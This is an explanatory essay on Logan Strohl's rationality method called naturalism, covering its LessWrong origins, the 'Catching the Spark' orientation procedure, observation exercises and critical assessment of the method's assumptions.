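# Logan Strohl's "Catching the Spark" and the step-by-step method of naturalism

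## What the method is for and where it came from

Naturalism is a method in which a person studies a subject by closely watching their own experience of it over a long time, during ordinary life. Logan Strohl, who writes about and teaches rationality techniques, devised it and has published most of the material on LessWrong. The site was Eliezer Yudkowsky's own blog in 2009, according to The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic*, and is now a forum where many people write about how to think more accurately. Strohl earlier worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on the same subject.

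The name "naturalism" has misled many readers on LessWrong, who took it in its usual philosophical sense, the view that nothing supernatural exists. Strohl had biology in mind, where a naturalist watches animals in their own surroundings and writes down what they do, without staging an experiment. Strohl wants to watch experiences in the same way. Someone studying fear waits for it to arise at work or while washing the dishes, instead of summoning it in meditation or a thought experiment, as Strohl thinks early phenomenologists such as Edmund Husserl roughly did. (Phenomenology is the study of experience as it appears to the person having it.) Strohl has since called the name a poor choice and may drop it.

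### The essays

Strohl published the first essay, *Catching the Spark*, on 30 January 2021, according to LessWrong's archive. The essay contains an orientation procedure, adapted from the first lesson of Strohl's course, and ends with a long defence of looking at things for oneself.

That April the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, gave Strohl $80,000 to develop the method. In the fund's *May 2021* report, the manager who wrote up the grant said that AI alignment researchers often found the open problems too big and ill-defined to make progress on, and that many established sciences seemed to have had the same trouble early on. The manager had glowing references for Strohl and saw the method as a descendant of Focusing, Eugene Gendlin's technique for putting a bodily sense of a problem into words, which alignment researchers often named as especially useful. The manager also thought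 the project would quite likely produce little of value, but the fund made the grant for the small chance of a large benefit.

Strohl posted "Intro to Naturalism", a series on the worldview behind the method, between 13 and 24 February 2022, according to the list at LessWrong's *Naturalism*. Duncan Sabien helped so much that he and Strohl debated whether to name him as coauthor. The series expands on a single sentence: "Knowing the territory takes patient and direct observation." "Territory" is LessWrong's usual word for the world as it is, as opposed to the "map", a person's beliefs about it. Strohl chose not to use the series to argue that the sentence is true or important, or to teach anyone how to act on it.

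Strohl taught the method in a second series, "The Nuts and Bolts of Naturalism", which ran from 22 April to 25 May 2023. In its opening essay, *Introducing the Nuts and Bolts Of Naturalism* (2023), Strohl compares the series to a very detailed syllabus and warns that nobody learns the violin from a book. The full programme takes a student about three months. In *The Nuts and Bolts of Naturalism*, Strohl divides a study into a start, in which the student becomes curious and looks afresh, and four phases: locating "fulcrum experiences" (those likely to change how one relates to the topic), learning to notice them, collecting observations, and experimenting. Strohl has also published demonstrations, beginning with *Investigating Fabrication* (2021) and continuing with a series in 2024.

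### Wrong concepts and wrong beliefs

Strohl introduces the gap between map and territory with the old saying that a man with one watch knows the time, and a man with two is never sure. The man with one watch gets a single definite answer, so he easily forgets that he knows the time only roughly. Concepts can mislead people in the same way. Some are harmless because everyone can see that people made them up; nobody thinks the constellation called the Great Bear is a real bear. But most concepts look much more like the things they stand for than a constellation does, so people mistake them for those things.

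A story from Strohl's childhood shows this most clearly. Having learned the alphabet song, Strohl believed that one of the letters was called "elemeno". When reading lessons became serious, Strohl asked the teacher which letter it was and couldn't make sense of the reply. A child who thinks that K comes before J has a false belief, which a teacher can correct by swapping the two letters. But no letter could answer Strohl's question, because Strohl had merged L, M, N and O into one. Until the child separates them, true statements about the alphabet will sound like nonsense.

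Strohl writes in *Catching the Spark* that naturalism is for people who are "deeply confused or lost" rather than "merely incorrect". It is mostly not meant for improving particular beliefs, and Strohl says that someone who only needs to change their mind about a proposition or shift some probabilities has quicker methods available. A reader of *Getting Started With Naturalism*, the second essay in the how-to series, described the series as help with generating the true hypotheses, whereas most advice is about evaluating the hypotheses one already has. Strohl called that description accurate.

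This is also why Strohl wants curiosity to drive a study. A person can learn from duty, ambition or a wish to solve a problem, but each of these motives requires a prior idea of the duty, prize or problem, and the person builds that idea from the same concepts that may be broken. Strohl conjectures that this is usually why people repeatedly try and fail to solve the same problem. In Strohl's view, curiosity depends less on having the right concepts beforehand, because a curious person compares perceptions of the world with other perceptions.

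In *Look At What's In Front Of You* (2023), Strohl says the method is often the wrong tool when expert opinion offers an easy answer, when the problem is technical, or when the person is certain they only need a yes or a no. The method is slow, and Strohl compares it to lifting weights.

### Original seeing

If the trouble lies in the concepts, the remedy must include a way of noticing what they leave out, which Strohl calls original seeing. For example, writers can miss typos in their own essays because they see the sentences they meant to write instead of the marks on the page. Reading the essay backward helps because it disrupts that expectation.

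Strohl has an exercise that trains the same thing on an object, preferably one you can hold, such as a pen or a box of tissues.

1. Write a sentence about what the object is and how you are relating to it.
2. Set a timer for two minutes, and snap your fingers each time you notice something new about the object. When in doubt, snap.
3. List the tactics that produced snaps. Then add tactics you did not use but could have.
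4. Snap for another minute.
5. Look back for borderline snaps, above all those where you doubted that the thing you had noticed was really about the object. Decide to count such cases fully from now on.
6. Snap for one last minute, and write a new sentence about the object and your relation to it.

Most of the exercise's effect comes from the third and fifth steps. Most people will have used up the obvious features (colour, shape, the maker's name) by the end of the first two minutes, and the list of tactics gives them ways of looking they had not tried. Someone who hesitates over whether the warmth of the pen, or the memory it calls up, is "about the pen" has found the edge of their concept of a pen, and under the rule for borderline snaps they then go past that edge. Strohl says that with practice one can do the exercise in a single quick motion without snapping.

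A couple of people who tried the exercise told Strohl they felt as though they were going crazy, or something close to it. Strohl doubts the exercise is dangerous, but advises anyone who becomes frightened or very uncomfortable to stop, do something normal such as making dinner, and only then think about what happened and whether to try again.

Original seeing is more central to the method than the first essay suggests. Strohl later reviewed *Catching the Spark* while rewriting it for the how-to, and judged its framing about half inaccurate. The essay presents the orientation procedure as a way to cultivate curiosity, but Strohl now thought curiosity was more of a side effect. Students had kept reaching the second month of a study with confusions that Strohl then had to clear up, and the procedure was mainly a way to do this at the start and make room for fresh observation.

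### The case for looking for oneself

The method requires people to trust, at least provisionally, what they notice on their own. Many educated people have learned not to. Strohl's impression is that they have heard so often that subjective experience is unreliable and anecdotes do not count that they do not think to check for themselves when a search engine cannot answer a question.

In the coda to *Catching the Spark*, Strohl traces how this came about, starting with the early Royal Society of London. John Aubrey walked around the stone monument at Avebury recording its details, and presented his findings to the Society in 1663. Robert Hooke put many different things under a microscope and drew what he saw. Later, Benjamin Franklin flew his kite near storm clouds, John Audubon set out to paint every bird species in North America and found twenty-five new ones, and Charles Darwin went to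 study geology and came back with questions about finches. None of them waited for an institution to tell them what was there. In the early twentieth century, some people were excited about making a science of experience itself, but this fitted badly with the larger scientific project, and by the 1960s behaviourist psychologists often denied that subjective experience existed at all.

This history is a sketch, and it is weak evidence because it includes only observers who turned out to be right. A list of equally patient observers who saw canals on Mars would support the opposite conclusion. Strohl grants part of this, acknowledging that people are extremely good at fooling themselves into confirming what they already believed, and that controlled trials and peer review exist for good reason. A more modest claim survives. Every observation, including a reading on a laboratory screen, reaches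 somebody as an experience, so it is careless to learn from observation all one's life without ever practising how to examine experience. Strohl compares the relation to that between eyes and literature. Plots and rhythms have nothing to do with optics, but a long-sighted reader still needs glasses to read.

Strohl illustrates the argument with a straw in a glass of water. Someone who sees this for the first time and wants to understand it could ask why straws bend in water, or why straws look to them as though they bend in water. Strohl argues that the second question leads to the behaviour of light sooner, even though it seems to be about the observer, because it doesn't assume that the straw itself bends. By the same reasoning, Strohl denies that people can choose between observing a cup and observing their reactions to it. They can only point their eyes at the cup and have an experience.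 Their choice is whether to know that they are doing this, and those who know it should end up with a picture of cups that has less of themselves in it.

That seems right about how to word the question, but it is less clear that it supports the rest of the method. The second question usefully leaves open whether the bend is in the straw, the water, the light or the eye. Looking carefully at the straw will not settle which; someone has to run a finger down it or pull it out. Strohl would agree, and insists that students make their observations while doing things. Strohl also thinks that some subjects are far more like the straw than others, and that the study of one's own reasoning is full of similarly misleading appearances.

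### Inner and outer subjects

The how-to's main worked example is the question "What leads me to form beliefs, other than attempts to guess the truth?" Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that this is an introspective question and that the whole series seemed to be about studying one's mind. Raemon had expected a good part of it to concern things outside the mind, and had once asked Strohl how a naturalist would learn about neural networks. Raemon thought it would have helped to take a second example through the same steps, one as different as possible from the first, such as why some things float. *Catching the Spark* had paired geometry with courage, and Raemon found that pairing useful.

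Strohl answered first that the examples were internal on purpose, since the series was meant to train rationality, and then that it was a mistake to divide topics into internal and external, because the method works where a mind meets the world. One example is the experience Strohl calls "puppeteering myself", which is roughly acting for an audience. It shows up during activities rather than in armchair reflection, such as when a more skilled builder is watching Strohl fasten wire mesh, or when a brush stroke fails because Strohl was imagining a social role instead of a particular shape or colour.

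Sabien explained the method with an analogy from physics. We learn about objects by throwing other objects at them and seeing what happens, and when we look at something, the objects thrown are photons. The eye receives photons and the brain works out what they bounced off, but we don't describe looking at a chair as studying photons. In this method, a person's own perceptions and emotional reactions play the role of the photons. The instructions spend a long time on these reactions in order to learn about whatever caused them, much as a parkour class spends time on push-ups before vaults.

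The analogy answers the charge about purpose, but it does little to resolve Raemon's practical difficulty. People can already perceive a chair from the light that reaches their eyes, and optics can explain how. Nobody has a comparable account of how to trace a flicker of unease back to its cause. The less of one a person has, the more likely they are to learn only about their reactions and not about what caused them.

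Strohl eventually granted that electromagnetism is much easier to study in this way than a habit of thought, because things outside the mind stay put and are less entangled with the tools one studies them with. For that reason Strohl wishes everyone would begin with plants and animals, where careless observers soon find that the real newt does not match the one they imagined. Raemon said that they were not insisting on a difference between the two kinds of subject, but predicting that an average reader would assume one and get lost if Strohl did not spell out the contrary assumption. Strohl offered to make small edits to the introduction and explained that a version of the method for all subjects would have to wait for later work. Raemon found nearly everything Strohl said reasonable but still could not tell what the series was meant to cover, since it mentioned courage, floating objects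 and comparative advantage as things one might study.

Another reader had raised a different doubt two years earlier, under *Catching the Spark*. Husserl's procedure for examining experience has two steps, setting aside one's assumptions and then the "reduction" proper, and he never left clear instructions for either. People tend to stall at the second, or to perform the first in words only. The reader suspected that so few people on LessWrong used such methods because outsiders cannot easily check whether they do anything. Some thinkers examined their experience and went on to discover something, but it is hard to show that the examining made the difference. Strohl replied with the finger-snapping exercise and asked whether the reader would accept it as a version of Husserl's reduction. The exercise does supply the missing instructions, in a form that anyone can try in ten minutes, but it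 does not show whether people who do it go on to discover more than they otherwise would.

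## From a vague interest to an experience to watch for

A study begins with a moment of curiosity, which Strohl calls a spark. Sparks are common, but most fade immediately. Someone who can't find one can wait until their gaze shifts and then ask why. Often, it shifted because they wanted to know something. Before the first lesson, Strohl's students spend two weeks noticing what draws them in and looking for things that seem exciting or important but also confusing, daunting or impossible.

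*Catching the Spark* describes a procedure for getting from a spark to a question that can guide a long study. Strohl thinks it best suits people who have only a rough idea of their subject ("Something about forecasting, maybe?") and people who want a problem to go away but are not curious about it. They state what they roughly believe about the subject, take the statement apart, and pick a question to pursue. Strohl numbers the steps to make them easier to read but hopes people will take them out of order and add their own.

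### Articulating a story

The person starts from a felt sense that they don't yet have words for. "Felt sense" is Gendlin's term for a bodily awareness that something matters. They try words and images until some seem to fit. Then they combine these into a "story", a short statement of what they more or less believe about the subject, and adjust it until it captures the core of the felt sense. Strohl treats the story as a rough hypothesis, so it has to be something that could be true or false. It can also be a series of images, a numerical model or a string of metaphors, as long as it seems to the person to assert something about the world and has parts they can consider separately.

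Strohl gives a test for each part of the procedure. Every part of a finished story should affect the person emotionally, at least a little. When they ask the felt sense whether anything is missing, they should get a "no" or a feeling of satisfaction.

Strohl's study of courage began with a video of a ten-year-old playing the drums to "Don't Stop Believing". The drums come in late in the song, and while the boy waited he moved around, sang along and twirled his sticks. Strohl would have waited frozen, gripping the sticks. Strohl was happy that someone could be like that and sad not to be. The word "alive" seemed to fit but left something out. Strohl also thought that the boy was fearless only because children don't know about danger, and that an adult could not be like him without becoming ignorant again, but part of Strohl kept insisting that it might be possible. After about a week Strohl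 had a story, which was that being oneself "in the world I find myself in" will require learning courage.

A second example is geometry, which Strohl knew almost nothing about. While using the Pythagorean theorem to work out the dimensions of a greenhouse roof, Strohl had wondered why the result had to be that way. "Calculation" did not fit the felt sense, "physical dimensions" came closer, and "inevitability" fit. The story became "I want mastery over the relative arrangements of physical properties."

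### Squinting at the story

The story comes out of the person's habitual ways of thinking, so they now take it apart. They list the assumptions in it, spending a little time on each substantial word. They should include assumptions so obvious that they hardly notice making them, and Strohl warns against listing only the shaky ones. Strohl found twenty in the sentence about courage, among them:

- It is possible to be other than myself.
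- I find myself in a particular kind of world.
- Courage is a thing.
- Courage is learnable.
- I do not currently know courage.

Next the person tilts their head at some of the items, "like a puppy who's just heard a kazoo", and asks whether it is really so simple. Strohl noticed, for example, that people say they "find" themselves somewhere when they did not choose to be there, and suspected that the word was a way of denying responsibility in advance. Strohl then supposed that courage does not exist. If so, people who believe in it are mixed up about fear, danger and responsibility, but the concept must still do something for them, and one can ask what. While tilting, the person notices which assumptions catch their interest. They only need to feel that something interesting is going on there, even if they doubt these assumptions no more than the others.

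Finally, the person brainstorms questions for five or twenty-five minutes, depending on how much the subject matters and how much time they have. Strohl's list for courage starts with "What is courage?", moves on to "Is courage a property of actions?", and ends with "What happens when I'm afraid?" The geometry list moves in a similar direction, from what "mastery" means to what would happen if Strohl built a shed. The person has probably squinted well if the subject now seems full of fascinating detail and they are eager to find out more.

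The procedure can take a long time. For two further examples, Strohl allowed five minutes each for the story, the assumptions, the head-tilting, the questions and the choice of quest, twenty-five minutes in all. Only the assumptions and the questions took the full five minutes. Strohl suggests that anyone unhappy with their pace try the same limits and accept an imperfect result. They can also warm up by naming animals for a minute, noting which strategies they used and missed, then repeating the exercise. Or they can skip the squinting and redo the whole procedure after a week of investigation.

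### Choosing a quest

To choose a quest, the person goes back to the felt sense behind the story and reads the list of questions, imagining what it would be like to investigate each one. They look for questions whose pursuit could change how they think about the subject, which Strohl calls conceptual cruxes. At the Center for Applied Rationality, a crux was a proposition that another belief rests on, but Strohl means something near the foundation of a person's whole way of thinking about the subject. From these questions, the person picks the one they would most enjoy and could make quick progress on. If they can't decide, they can try two questions briefly. When a quest is good, the person can tell that it matters to the felt sense, is at least a little excited, and has already begun to make plans.

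Strohl narrowed the list of questions about courage to what kind of thing courage is, what it means to be oneself, and "What happens when I'm afraid?" Strohl chose the last because it was obvious where to look. In the geometry example, Strohl passed over the difference between geometry and topology, which would have meant reading texts written for people who know more mathematics. The quest became finding out what kind of thing the "relative arrangement of physical properties" is, which Strohl could do with a school textbook or by looking at a tree.

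In a more practical timed example, Strohl started from the story "Seedlings are tricky" and arrived at the quest of finding a plant that is very hard to grow from seed and raising it to maturity. This is more a project than a question, and it is not obvious which concept it could overturn. But a season of failed seedlings could test one of the listed assumptions, that the trickiness belongs to the seedlings and not to the gardener.

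All of Strohl's tests of success are feelings, felt by the same person whose concepts may be broken. Strohl relies on them because, according to *Getting Started With Naturalism*, someone who orients by abstract reasoning alone will let their explicit models drown out their intuitions and then struggle to perceive anything new. This assumes that a felt sense can contain something explicit models lack.

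### Gendlin's argument for the felt sense

Gendlin defended that assumption when he presented his own practice, Thinking at the Edge. Several readers told Strohl that the orientation procedure was very similar to that practice. Strohl knew little about it but guessed that the two of them had developed Focusing in similar directions.

*Introduction to "Thinking At the Edge"* (Gendlin, 2004) describes a way for people to put into new terms something they sense but cannot yet say. The method grew out of a course on theory construction that Gendlin taught at the University of Chicago, and he credits Mary Hendricks with the idea of making it a practice. *Thinking at the Edge (TAE) Steps* (Gendlin and Hendricks, 2004) gives fourteen steps. The person writes the crux of a felt sense in one short sentence, underlines the key word, writes out its dictionary definition and notices that this is not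 what they meant. They try a second word and a third, find that neither fits, and then write new, often odd sentences to say what they had wanted each word to mean. The last five steps are optional and are for building a formal theory.

The two procedures begin in much the same way, with a felt sense, a short sentence and a suspicion of each word in it. But Gendlin and Hendricks tell people to choose a field in which they have years of experience, and to work on something they know rather than a question. Gendlin's main example also depends on experience. An experienced pilot says the look of the weather gives him an odd sense of doubt, although the forecast is clear. His passenger should stay at home, because the pilot already knows what the profession knows, so his doubt may reflect something more.

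That is a good argument for trusting pilots. It is a much weaker argument for consulting a felt sense about geometry when, like Strohl, you know almost no geometry. But Strohl needs less from the felt sense than Gendlin does. Gendlin wants to articulate what it contains, whereas Strohl uses it to decide where to look first, and a wrong choice wastes only a few days of observation.

### Strohl's criticism and other ways to start

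In the later review that questioned the curiosity framing, Strohl also said that *Catching the Spark* attempts too much. It tries to give instructions, demonstrate them and explain the philosophy behind them, and Strohl thought it fell short on all three. Strohl had rushed it out as a more or less stand-alone piece to get funding for the rest of the work. Most of the demonstrations came from memory and were not varied enough, and Strohl would have preferred notes made in real time, including notes by other people. The courage example is especially weak in this respect, because Strohl had no notes from that stage of the study, recreated the assumptions and questions afterwards, and suspected that they reflected a later view of courage more than the original one. Strohl still endorsed the procedure.

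By 2023 Strohl was presenting the procedure as one starting place among several. *Getting Started With Naturalism* recommends that almost everyone try at least part of it, but warns that it can be "quite a slog", especially for someone working alone. The alternatives suit different difficulties:

- **Keeping a log.** For a week, the person makes a short note whenever something seems related to the subject, then looks for what stands out. A note about parenting might describe a child crying on a tram and a mother telling it to stop. Strohl usually starts this way, because it works even for someone who barely knows what the subject is.
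- **Practising noticing.** Someone who forgets to take notes can set the subject aside and spend a day or a week noticing one harmless thing, such as smells, dogs or bright red objects.
- **Taking a nature course.** Strohl offers a free month-long course in observing living things. People who learn on subjects with little at stake tend to avoid the common mistakes later.
- **Inventing a new start.** Any beginning will do if it produces curiosity and original seeing.

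Strohl also describes a person who could skip all of this. They had found comparative advantage useful and wanted to recognise it outside economics. Comparative advantage is the principle that people gain by each doing what they give up least to do. The person knew precisely what they wanted to study, was more curious than desperate to fix something, and showed no sign of deep confusion. Strohl seldom meets such people. Deep confusion is also hard for anyone to rule out on their own, because Strohl designed the method for people whose confusion may be invisible to them.

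### Where the data live

Strohl advises against trying to answer the quest right away. Someone who asks what leads people to form beliefs, apart from attempts to guess the truth, can immediately answer "motivated reasoning", but that answer comes from a model they already had. In the first main phase of a study, the person instead uses the quest to find fresh observations, which should lead them to better questions.

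Fresh observations are easy to make. For example, Strohl looks at a chair and sees for the first time that its weave makes many little squares. It is harder to find observations that could change how a person relates to the subject. Strohl (2023) explains how to look for these fulcrum experiences in *Locating Fulcrum Experiences*.

Strohl's fulcrum for courage was fear. Strohl had implicitly assumed that courage means doing things one is afraid of. After watching fear closely, Strohl found a range of mental reactions to being afraid, and the old idea "simply crumbled". Strohl came to think that courage depends much more on where a person's actions come from, and how that relates to their values, than on what they do.

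The assumption that Strohl eventually dropped is not among the twenty listed while squinting. The question "Is courage a property of actions?" comes close, but Strohl recreated that list of questions later and may have had the answer in mind. So the example gives little reason to think that squinting exposes the crucial assumption. It gives more reason to go and watch fear, since that is when Strohl's idea of courage changed. It doesn't show that the new idea is more accurate than the old one, since a person can replace one mistaken concept with another.

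To guess at a fulcrum, the person asks, "Where do the data live?" Data on Indiana speech are found in the conversation of people who grew up in Indiana, and data on why things float may be found near the surface of a pond. Strohl had no ready answer for the question about beliefs and looked for a reference experience, a situation one can replay in the mind to generate guesses.

Strohl remembered doing badly on a first logic exam in college. The course was required for the philosophy major, and Strohl was used to getting top grades. Afterwards, alone in a chapel, Strohl thought about dropping the course, concluded "I can't be a philosopher", and reflected that studying only religion would mean less reading. Strohl was forming beliefs about abilities and options, in large part out of a wish to feel better. From this memory, Strohl inferred that the data might be found in attempts to relieve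 psychological discomfort.

Strohl recommends finding several reference experiences before settling on a guess. Other candidates for the same quest included arguments on the internet, receiving criticism, and reasoning while other people watch. A person can test a candidate by completing the sentence "If only I really understood what was happening in the moments when...". A good candidate tends to create a feeling of possibility.

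Strohl acknowledges that "attempts to relieve psychological discomfort" is nearly another name for motivated reasoning, the answer that first came to mind, but thinks the new description is far more useful because it approaches motivated reasoning from the inside. This is a fair defence, since people usually diagnose motivated reasoning after the fact but can catch themselves trying to escape discomfort while they are doing it.

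### From a memory to a sensation

The person still has to recognise the experience when it comes up, so they replay the reference experience and ask what its most important moments felt like. In the chapel, Strohl's thoughts were "writhing, reaching, and contorting". But the reaction to the exam was unusually strong, and Strohl might not feel anything quite like it in the coming week.

So the person also looks for whatever they can perceive right now that comes closest to the experience. While writing the essay, Strohl noticed a quiet kind of reaching, towards the next words and the reader's mind. Strohl was also slightly restless, and kept sipping water, shifting in the chair and exerting a sort of pressure to stay focused. These adjustments felt a little like running away or ignoring something. After comparing this faint version with the strong one, Strohl decided to watch for ignoring,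 running away and reaching.

A longer list included a wrenching feeling with time pressure and "puppeteering myself", the sense of acting for an audience. The person should choose one to three items. Strohl gives three criteria for choosing, each with a drawback.

| Criterion | Strohl's example | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and obvious | Reaching for a particular outcome | Quick contact with the subject | It may happen so often that the person has to narrow it at once |
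| Exciting | A wrenching feeling with time pressure | More motivation to keep watching | Excitement may reflect the person's old way of thinking |
| Confusing | "Puppeteering myself" | Good odds of early progress, if the person gets any grip on it | It takes much skill and sometimes fails |

Strohl often chooses the confusing item but almost never recommends it to someone on their first study. The wrenching feeling is also difficult because a person would probably have to learn to notice wrenching and time pressure separately before watching for both together.

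Some readers saw these instructions as little more than advice to pay attention. Strohl replied that people can redirect their attention but can hardly increase the total amount for long without dramatically changing their lives. The preparation is meant to help them redirect a lot of attention quickly at the right moment.

When the chosen experience happens, the person makes a marking gesture, such as tapping a leg or wiggling the fingers, and can also think "I noticed". The gesture is neutral and creates a moment in which they only observe. It also helps many people remember the event that evening. Strohl finds it especially valuable with unpleasant experiences. Someone studying how they criticise their partner may be ashamed and want to look away, but the tap reminds them that they succeeded in noticing the criticism, even if they failed by making it.

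A plan may last only a day or two at this stage. Someone who has been watching for "ignoring something" may decide by evening that "actively looking away" is closer to what matters, and watch for that the next day. If the study feels dull, they ask what was missing from the experiences so far and look for one that has it.

People also find themselves tapping for something that "shouldn't count". In Strohl's experience, both alone and with students, the unplanned experience often turns out to matter more than the one they had planned to watch for. Strohl attributes this to the person's perception changing faster than their concepts. Some of these taps may be mistakes, though, and the person can find out only by watching the new experience for a while.

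### Painful and rare experiences

Some people will find a reference experience that they don't want to look at. Strohl says that gentleness and patience usually work better than ruthlessness. These people can study the opposite, such as running towards something instead of away from it, or a more pleasant neighbouring subject. They can study the resistance itself, which Strohl has found more likely than almost anything else to change a person's relationship to a subject. They can also begin with a "toy", a low-stakes situation that they control.

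People who can't find a suitable memory can make up a scene, imagine being a character in a book or film, or ask others for stories. They need to be able to walk through the scene in vivid detail, but it doesn't have to be accurate.

If the experience seems too rare to study, Strohl first advises watching for it for three days anyway, because people sometimes misjudge how often something happens by a factor of ten or more. After that, a person can look for fainter versions of the experience, a single component of it (such as writhing without the reaching and contorting), or something related but more common. For example, someone interested in doubting their own sanity could start with feeling confused.

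This phase sometimes takes a few days, but two to four weeks is common. One person working with Strohl compared it to "massaging conditioner into matted hair" while part of them wanted to fetch a razor. The practitioner keeps returning to the story and the quest to ask whether what they are seeing could affect them. They are probably ready to move on when they have latched on to one kind of experience, have many questions about it, and would rather stay with it than look elsewhere.

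## Observing, collecting and experimenting

By the end of the first phase, a person has chosen an experience to watch for but has not yet looked at it closely. Strohl calls the second phase "getting your eyes on", a phrase from hunting morels, the wrinkled brown mushrooms that Strohl's family gathered each spring in southern Indiana. Morels look much like the forest floor. A hunter who spots the first one squats down and watches it for a full minute before picking it. Strohl guesses that the long stare trains the brain to treat that pattern of wrinkles as important, so that the next mushroom stands out. The second phase is meant to make an experience that usually goes unnoticed stand out in the same way.

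### Taking a snapshot

The person tries to catch the experience just once, over a day or a week, and slows down as much as possible when it comes. They then take a "phenomenological snapshot", a record of everything in their attention at that moment. A camera pointed at a squirrel also records the bark and the colour of the sky, which a painter could choose to leave out. Like the camera, the snapshot includes whatever is there, and the person uses their guess about the experience only to decide when to look. One that Strohl took while writing included the sound of rain from a speaker, the red-brown of a wooden door, the pressure of the keys, and a tightness in the chest that seemed tied to the search for the next word.

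Strohl uses the term "reflective awareness" for observing one's own state in a way that would allow one to record it. To explain how this differs from ordinary awareness, Strohl asks the reader, "Are you thirsty right now?" Anyone who really tries to answer has to do something with their mind to check. Even if they can't tell, they learn that they can't. A snapshot extends the check from thirst to as much of one's experience as possible. Beginners can take a partial snapshot by asking a single question, such as "What do my thoughts feel like?"

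Strohl aims for three snapshots in a week and almost always benefits from writing them down. Someone who can't stop, perhaps because they are giving a presentation, can relive the moment as soon as they are free. After a few days, one reader reported getting good at noticing their chosen experience but still having little sense of everything else going on at the time. Noticing and describing seem to be separate skills, and this phase needs both.

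The experience also has to be "well-formed". It must be the person's own, consist of something present rather than something missing, and be noticeable in a single moment, or at least within five seconds. "When my mother is frustrated with me" fails because the frustration is hers. "When I see that her brow is furrowed" works, and so may "when I suspect she's frustrated".

### Three days without a tap

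Strohl was stuck in this phase while writing the instructions for it. Strohl was studying how people prepare for sensations they know are coming, and planned to watch for anything done mentally to make such a sensation tolerable or pleasant, but after three days had not tapped once.

Strohl's remedy for this is to watch for a broader class of experiences if the original one probably hasn't happened, and to make the target more specific if it probably has. Strohl strongly suspected that it had happened many times, and judged the plan too vague to match anything a person could feel. So Strohl looked for a reference experience and thought of Dance Dance Revolution, a video game in which symbols for dance steps scroll up the screen and the player shifts their weight in time to make each step. Strohl then imagined the moment before switching on a noisy garbage disposal. In Strohl's house, people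 call out "Loud sound!" first, which somehow makes the noise easier to bear. Both cases suggested "tensing up and getting ready", which became the new target.

The example stops there, so it shows how to repair a target but not whether the repair worked. Strohl thought the match was probably imperfect. The repaired target is still a clear improvement, because a person can feel themselves tense up and would learn something from another three days without a tap.

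A phone app that sends reminders at random times can also help. Strohl sets it to three a day and asks at each one what has come closest to the chosen experience since the last reminder. Abstract subjects such as planning are harder. Strohl's published hour-long workshop on these, *How To Observe Abstract Objects*, includes a version of the finger-snapping exercise in which people tap a leg instead.

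### Is confusion a good sign?

People in this phase often start to doubt that their subject exists. They ask whether failure is real, or whether planning is possible. Some despair at feeling more lost than when they began, but Strohl says deep confusion is usually an excellent sign. The method is for people whose concepts do not fit the world, so when they look at the world directly, they should expect to see things those concepts can't make sense of. If everything still made sense, they might only be seeing what they expected.

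This argument gives a reason not to quit at the first sign of confusion. It does not show that a confused study is going well, since a badly chosen target or careless watching would also leave a person confused. Strohl is fairly cautious, saying only that the person "may well be" looking instead of making things up, and lets them go back and choose another experience. But Strohl describes no result from which the person should conclude that the study has failed. If both confusion and clarity count in favour of continuing, a person could go on for months without learning anything.

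Drawing on 40 years of sampling people's experience, Hurlburt (2018) warns in *Pristine Experience, the Feeling of Veracity, Iteration, and the Bracketing of Presuppositions* that it is risky to use a feeling of truthfulness as a guide. A feeling of productive confusion deserves the same suspicion. The written snapshots are a better test. Specific details that the old concept can't accommodate are a reason to continue. If after several weeks the snapshots contain little besides the question of whether the subject exists, the person has a reason to stop or change the target.

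### Collecting every instance

The first instances a person catches may be unusual, perhaps because they are stronger than most, so in the third phase the person tries to notice every instance. Strohl explains this phase in *Naturalist Collection* (2023). Each time the person notices an instance, they make the marking gesture and add one to a tally, in their head, in a notebook or on a knitting counter. Each day they try to beat their high score.

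People who enjoy the game start seeking out situations that produce the experience. Strohl admits that this skews the data on how the experience shows up in daily life, but thinks the practice is worth it. In Strohl's experience, people with much higher tallies in the first week or two are far better at catching instances they didn't set up in the third and fourth weeks. They can drop the tally once they notice the experience easily.

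Most people can't mark an experience as it happens at first. Strohl describes four stages and compares them to tracking an animal.

| When the person notices | Strohl's comparison |
|---|---|
| Looking back over the day or week | Old, cracked footprints |
| Moments afterwards | Tracks in mud that is still warm |
| While it is happening | The animal standing in view |
| Just before it happens | A rustling in the bushes |

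Remembering an instance in the evening earns a full point. The fourth stage is impossible for some things, such as seeing a shooting star, but it is usually the goal for thoughts and emotions, because the person can then watch the conditions that lead to the experience. A reader who was practising widening their attention during conversations said the stages fitted well and placed themselves between the second and third.

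Strohl goes too far in claiming that someone who can watch these conditions unfold no longer has to guess how the experience comes about. Seeing that one feeling regularly comes before another does not show that it causes the other. Watching may also change what happens. *Micro-Phenomenology as Experientially Based Access to Consciousness* quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel on this old problem. He says his thoughts and itches either vanish as he thinks about them or remain in a self-conscious, interrupted form.

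### Predict, observe, update

People struggle to notice an experience if they have a poor idea of how it feels. Strohl's remedy is the "predict, observe, update" (POU) loop, which a one-minute exercise demonstrates. You imagine, as vividly as you can, the sensation of stroking the back of one hand with a finger of the other. Then you do it and notice what you got wrong. You then imagine it and do it again to see whether your second prediction was better.

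The prediction has to be an imagined sensation, not a description in words. Strohl's example is base rate neglect, which is judging how likely something is by how well the details fit, while forgetting how common that sort of thing is. Someone who meets a quiet, bookish stranger may guess that he is a librarian, although there are far more salespeople than librarians. Nobody can watch for "base rate neglect", because the term describes from the outside something the person is failing to do. Strohl predicts that from the inside it feels like "diving into the fitting-together-ness of characteristics", a circling preoccupation that brings a small burst of pleasure at each match.

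One reader replied that they would never have described base rate neglect that way, then noticed that they had no idea what it felt like. They suspected that most people make up much of what they think their experience is like, and so find accurate descriptions disorienting. Strohl thought this was a good guess about why some readers give up on the essays. But the same reader also pointed out that people's experiences differ. Strohl had not yet studied base rate neglect and expected the description to be at least a little wrong.

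The person knows when the predicted event is taking place in the finger example, but not in the case of base rate neglect. Strohl acknowledges that the experience a person observes may not be the one they made the prediction about, or that one prediction may match several different experiences. More loops will refine the description of a feeling, but they won't show that the feeling accompanies the mistake. To test that, the person needs problems with known answers, so they can check whether they get more wrong when the feeling is present.

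### Scoring something unwanted

Keeping score could do harm when the experience is a bad one, such as being too angry to think straight. Strohl calls this worry perfectly reasonable but says that people who have it and try the tally anyway almost never find their lives have got worse. Strohl attributes this to the weeks they have already spent considering their values and observing closely. If they are wholly sure they want less anger, the wish for a high score will not override that.

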